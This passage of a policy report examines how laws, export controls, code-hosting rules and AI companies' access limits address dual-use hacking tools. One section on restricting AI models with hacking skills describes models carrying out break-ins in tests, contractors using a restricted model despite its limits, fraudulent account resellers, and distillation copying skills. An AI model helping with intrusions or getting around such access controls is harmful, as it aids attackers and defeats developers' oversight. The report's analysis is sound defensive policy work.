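Many countries have similar offences because of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 covers making, selling, obtaining, importing, distributing or possessing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, as well as passwords or similar data that give access to a computer system. It applies only if the person acts intentionally and without right, and intends the item to be used for one of those offences.

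The convention's drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought this would be too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal could use. The word "primarily" is their compromise, and they expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. Article 6 also exempts tools made for purposes such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries can opt out of most of the article, but not of the ban on selling or distributing passwords. This ban matters in machine learning environments because a stolen key is often enough to take data out of them.

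EU Directive 2013/40 has a similar rule in Article 7. It covers the same two kinds of item, but countries don't have to punish possession and can exempt minor cases. They must set a maximum sentence of at least two years. According to the directive's preamble, even a tool particularly suitable for attacks may have a legitimate purpose, such as testing security, so prosecutors must prove a direct intention that someone use it for a crime.

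Under these rules, Hawkins's team could publish MLOKit for authorised tests without committing an offence, and the developers of TruffleHog and Rclone could likewise publish their tools. A person who rented out an infostealer and helped customers sort the stolen passwords would have a much weaker defence. AsyncRAT falls between these cases and is harder to judge. Its author published it as a free remote-control program for legitimate administration, but it accounted for 35% of the servers Recorded Future linked to programs of that type in 2025. A prosecutor would need evidence of the author's intent, which the program's popularity with criminals doesn't provide.

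Some national laws protect researchers better than others. In the United Kingdom, supplying a tool is an offence if the supplier believes it is "likely to be used" in a computer crime, a lower standard than intent. The developer of almost any well-known testing program could reasonably believe that some criminal will use it. When Germany introduced its own offence in 2007, some researchers took their tools offline. Two years later, Germany's Constitutional Court said the offence did not cover dual-use programs that were merely suitable for crime.

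These laws also depend on cooperation between countries. Russia has not joined the Budapest Convention, and its constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Lumma's developer could probably be charged in any EU country, but he could be arrested only if he traveled to a country willing to cooperate.

### Export controls and the Pall Mall Process

Governments can also require a licence before a company sells hacking tools abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to those controls in 2013 after European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and each member has to put the controls into its own law.

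The definition covers software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes the computer run outside instructions. The controls apply to the systems used to create, deliver or command this software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the software itself. They could therefore cover a program for managing infostealer infections, but criminals who rent out such programs won't apply for export licences.

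Researchers objected that the definition covered ordinary security work. Someone who finds a flaw often writes a small program to prove it is real and explains the method to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. An American proposal of May 2015 could have required a licence for that explanation. Later that year HP withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty about the export rules. The United States dropped its proposal after hundreds of critical comments and went back to negotiate.

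In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted the exchange of information needed to report flaws or respond to attacks from its export controls. The United States then adopted a narrower rule, which took effect in March 2022 and lets companies send most security tools to most countries without a licence. Researchers' objections led to these changes, but companies still have to work out whether a product or customer falls outside the exemptions. New controls are difficult to agree on because all members must consent, including Russia.

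Wassenaar also excludes software that is freely available to the public, so TruffleHog, Impacket and the published worm code would be outside the controls. Rclone would be outside them anyway because it isn't intrusion software. Export licensing can restrict a company that sells spyware to governments, but it has very little effect on the tools that thieves have used against machine learning teams.

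The Pall Mall Process deals with the same commercial market. Britain and France started it in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together to address the sale and use of hacking tools and services. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for governments, which more than 20 countries supported. They agreed, for example, to oversee their own use of such tools and to consider a supplier's record before buying. Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies are based, was not among the code's first supporters.

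It probably has the most influence through government purchasing, because spyware companies need large customers. It has little power over an infostealer developer whose customers are criminals. Researchers have also asked governments to exempt authorised testing and the reporting of flaws from any new restrictions, so that the experience with Wassenaar isn't repeated.

### Rules at code-hosting sites

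A code-hosting site can act faster than a court, but it has to decide which tools to allow. In March 2021, while criminals were attacking Microsoft Exchange email servers, GitHub removed a researcher's working demonstration of an attack on them. Other researchers complained that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was protecting its own product, and that defenders needed the code to test their systems.

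GitHub rewrote its policy that June. The new policy explicitly allows dual-use security tools and research into malware, but bans using GitHub to directly support attacks that cause technical harm. For example, a researcher may publish an infostealer's code for study, but a criminal may not use GitHub to deliver it to victims. GitHub can also restrict dual-use material in rare cases of very widespread abuse, and the material's author can appeal.

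This rule is better suited to stopping a live attack than to keeping code from criminals. When GitHub and Vercel removed the malicious Paperclip skills, agents could no longer download the setup guide from them. Removing a worm's source code achieves less, because people may already have copied it and can republish it elsewhere. Removing a new tool may still usefully delay attackers while companies patch the flaw it exploits.

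### Restricting AI models with strong hacking skills

AI companies have more control than a code-hosting site because a closed model runs on their own servers. They can refuse a request or close an account, and the customer has no copy of the model. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which places fewer restrictions on security work for people who verify their identity. Anthropic went further that April with Claude Mythos Preview, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

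The break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests show the capabilities that such limits keep from criminals. A criminal with the same models and no safeguards could get help with an entire intrusion, including parts that once required specialists.

The evidence that restrictions work is encouraging but limited. There is no known malicious cyber activity on Anthropic's strongest models, which could mean that the safeguards deterred or stopped attackers, or that Anthropic failed to notice some of them. Contractors used Mythos Preview for about two weeks despite its limited release, so limiting release isn't secure by itself. Identity checks on ordinary accounts are probably even weaker, because the resellers described earlier ran tens of thousands of accounts under false pretences.

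Openly available models limit how long access restrictions can work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate was for general ability, so the lag for hacking skills could be longer or shorter. Once a company has published a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, neither the company nor any government can take them back. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 requires expensive hardware, but an attacker can rent it or use a stolen cloud account.

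Distillation can shorten the delay further. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, a company that restricts its strongest model also has to prevent competitors from copying the skills of the models it does sell.

A few months' head start can still help if defenders use it. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a popular AI gateway three months before an open model could. If the maintainers take a month to publish a fix, the insurer has two months to install it, and the head start won't protect it if it takes four. The first known attack on the LiteLLM database flaw came within six days of the flaw becoming public in April, so slow updates could quickly waste the head start.

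Restricted release also leaves out many defenders. Large technology companies are more likely to get early access than a mid-sized insurer or the volunteers who maintain a small Python package, but attackers may target any of them. It therefore makes sense to also help defenders without access, for example by having the selected organisations test widely used open-source software.

Limits on the strongest models are most useful against attacks that require new software flaws or many steps without human help. They do much less to prevent simple data theft. LAMEHUG collected documents with the help of an open model that is small by current standards, and Shai-Hulud searched for keys without any AI.

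### Why nobody can withhold Rclone

General-purpose transfer software is among the hardest tools to restrict. Rclone's code is public, its licence allows anyone to copy and share it, and many software repositories carry it. If a government persuaded Rclone's developers to remove it, this would inconvenience administrators who use it for backups, but attackers would keep their copies or switch to one of the many alternatives. Every major operating system also comes with programs that can send files over a network.

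An identity check on downloads wouldn't help much either, because anyone who passed it could give the copy to someone else. Cloud providers can close an account that receives stolen data, which is more practical because they control the account.

Rented infostealers are easier to disrupt because their customers need working servers, updates and a supplier they trust. Recorded Future's rankings are consistent with this. Five of the ten leading infostealers of 2024 dropped out of the top ten in 2025, compared with three of the ten leading remote-control programs, many of which are open source. The numbers are small, and police action wasn't the only reason for the changes. Renting out a tool also doesn't guarantee that the supplier keeps control of it, since Lumma's most expensive plan, at $20,000, included its source code.

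Access to commercial testing tools can be partly restricted. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% over two years, after it worked with Microsoft and others to take down the servers running them. Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the servers that Recorded Future linked to security testing tools in 2025, partly because its leaked code had circulated for years. That figure includes servers run by legitimate testers.
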